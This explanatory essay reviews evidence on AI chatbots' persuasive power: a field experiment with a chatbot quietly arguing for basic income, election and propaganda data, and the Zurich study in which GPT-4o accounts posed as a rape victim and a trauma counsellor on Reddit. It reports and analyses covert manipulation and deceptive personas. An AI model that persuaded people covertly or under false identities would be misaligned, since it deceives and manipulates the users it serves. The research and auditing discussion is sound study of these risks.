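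People clearly noticed that the chatbot in the open conversation was biased and trying to persuade them, yet it changed their minds much more than the main service did. They had used the main service for about three months and the chatbot was new to them, so familiarity was evidently not necessary for persuasion here. Participants who had trusted the service most beforehand responded more to quiet persuasion (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

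### What the field experiment can't show

The experiment covered only one policy. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a well-publicised election. They also paid people to have conversations and added features that encouraged discussion of the economy, so ordinary users might see fewer arguments than the participants did.

A determined company could go further than the researchers did by training a model to be persuasive instead of only instructing it, or by having it draw on biased sources. It could also raise the subject more often, though users would be more likely to notice. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. Nobody knows whether the first effect lasted, because it was so small that the researchers cancelled a second follow-up.

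Twelve weeks is also short compared with the relationship imagined in the argument about a trusted AI adviser. One or two sentences about basic income in a conversation about household bills are also very different from that adviser's campaign against the politician's aide. The experiment is better evidence about a company that wants to shift public opinion slightly without being caught.

### Elections, fake accounts and a Reddit forum

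In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if chatbots were as persuasive in ordinary life as in experiments, the effects should be visible by now. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost badly. If the advertisements had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

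Tadepalli also cites a campaign that used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand targeted. Foreign governments' propaganda has apparently done no better. OpenAI's first report on covert campaigns that used its models described five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

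These examples show that campaigns and governments have had trouble getting people's attention, but they provide little evidence about how persuasive AI is once it has that attention. An AI-generated advertisement can't answer objections the way a chatbot can. Many things affect an election, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. OpenAI can report only the covert campaigns it detects, and a successful one might be better hidden.

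Tadepalli thinks experiments make persuasion unusually easy because people who sign up have agreed to pay attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI by default. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise thinks that being persuasive is the easy part, getting someone's attention is hard, and changing an established view is harder still. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news however much they use AI, and that AI will matter more by making it cheaper to produce political material and monitor people.

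Linch's best guess in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, is that AI is somewhere between an ordinary person and an average professional at persuasion in general. This is broader than what the experiments test, since it includes building relationships, holding attention and spreading new ideologies. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, but also describes a case that points the other way.

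Researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The AI accounts appear to have changed more minds than about 98% of the forum's real users. OpenAI had earlier asked paid raters to judge arguments GPT-4o wrote in the forum's style, and the raters placed them at about the 78th percentile. The Zurich researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

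The AI accounts used false identities. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. These identities suggested first-hand knowledge, which may explain some of the difference between the two results. Another possible reason is that OpenAI's raters judged how good the arguments were, not whether they had changed anyone's mind.

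The Reddit experiment is good evidence that AI can persuade people who don't know they are in a study. But people go to that forum to hear the other side, so the result is weak evidence of how widely AI could persuade people elsewhere. To get similar results on a large scale, a propagandist would have to find many other places where people ask strangers to change their minds.

### When people ask because they don't know

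Nearly all the evidence in this section concerns political opinions. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against views that most participants already held, on a subject they had usually not asked about. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together has no view to defend and wants an answer. They are certain to receive the message because they requested it, and they may need little more than trust to accept it.

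Two experiments suggest that trust contributes to persuasion even when a chatbot gives reasons. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists. ChatGPT was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view with everyone, but it persuaded people less if they had read beforehand that its training data favoured the opposing party. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots were less persuasive on British policy issues when people first saw a card disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and giving its exact instructions.

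The social media test gives slight evidence about factual beliefs outside a single conversation. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far people who had talked to the one-sided chatbot differed from those who had talked to the balanced one. Negative numbers mean less agreement.

| Statement | During the test | Three weeks later | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists agree that social media is harmful for mental health | −0.19 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
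| Too much social media harms young people's mental health | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.07 (could be chance) |
| Children under 16 should be banned from social media | −0.05 (could be chance) | −0.06 (could be chance) | −0.02 (could be chance) |

The chatbot changed what people thought scientists believed, and that change was still detectable eight weeks later. It had no clear effect on whether they wanted to ban children from social media. This fits the idea that chatbots have more influence where people have to defer, since people can form an opinion about a ban from their own values and experience but must rely on others to know what scientists think. The evidence is only suggestive because the researchers did not plan the comparison in advance and the differences between the statements are small.

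The change may have left some people with a more accurate idea of how far scientists agree. The one-sided chatbot was told, among other things, to point to research that found small, null or positive effects of social media, and the balanced version's instructions described the research as mixed.

Records of conversations can show how often people ask for medical or technical answers, but records alone can't show whether people believed the answers. A user who asks about a drug and then closes the window may have followed the advice, ignored it or called a pharmacist. To find out, researchers would have to contact users afterwards, as Velez and colleagues did with surveys.

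Zaller's two steps show why a biased answer about medicine could matter as much as political persuasion, even if far fewer people saw it. Suppose a chatbot with 10 million users quietly argues for basic income and changes the opinion of 1% of them, the best estimate from the field experiment. It would persuade 100,000 people. Suppose instead that it favours one brand of painkiller over an equally good, cheaper one. If only 2% of users ask about painkillers and half of those who ask believe the answer, it would also persuade 100,000 people.

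Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect hidden persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change. This should work well for elections and other subjects that many people already watch. But an auditor would find a bias about painkillers, for example, only if they thought to ask about them.
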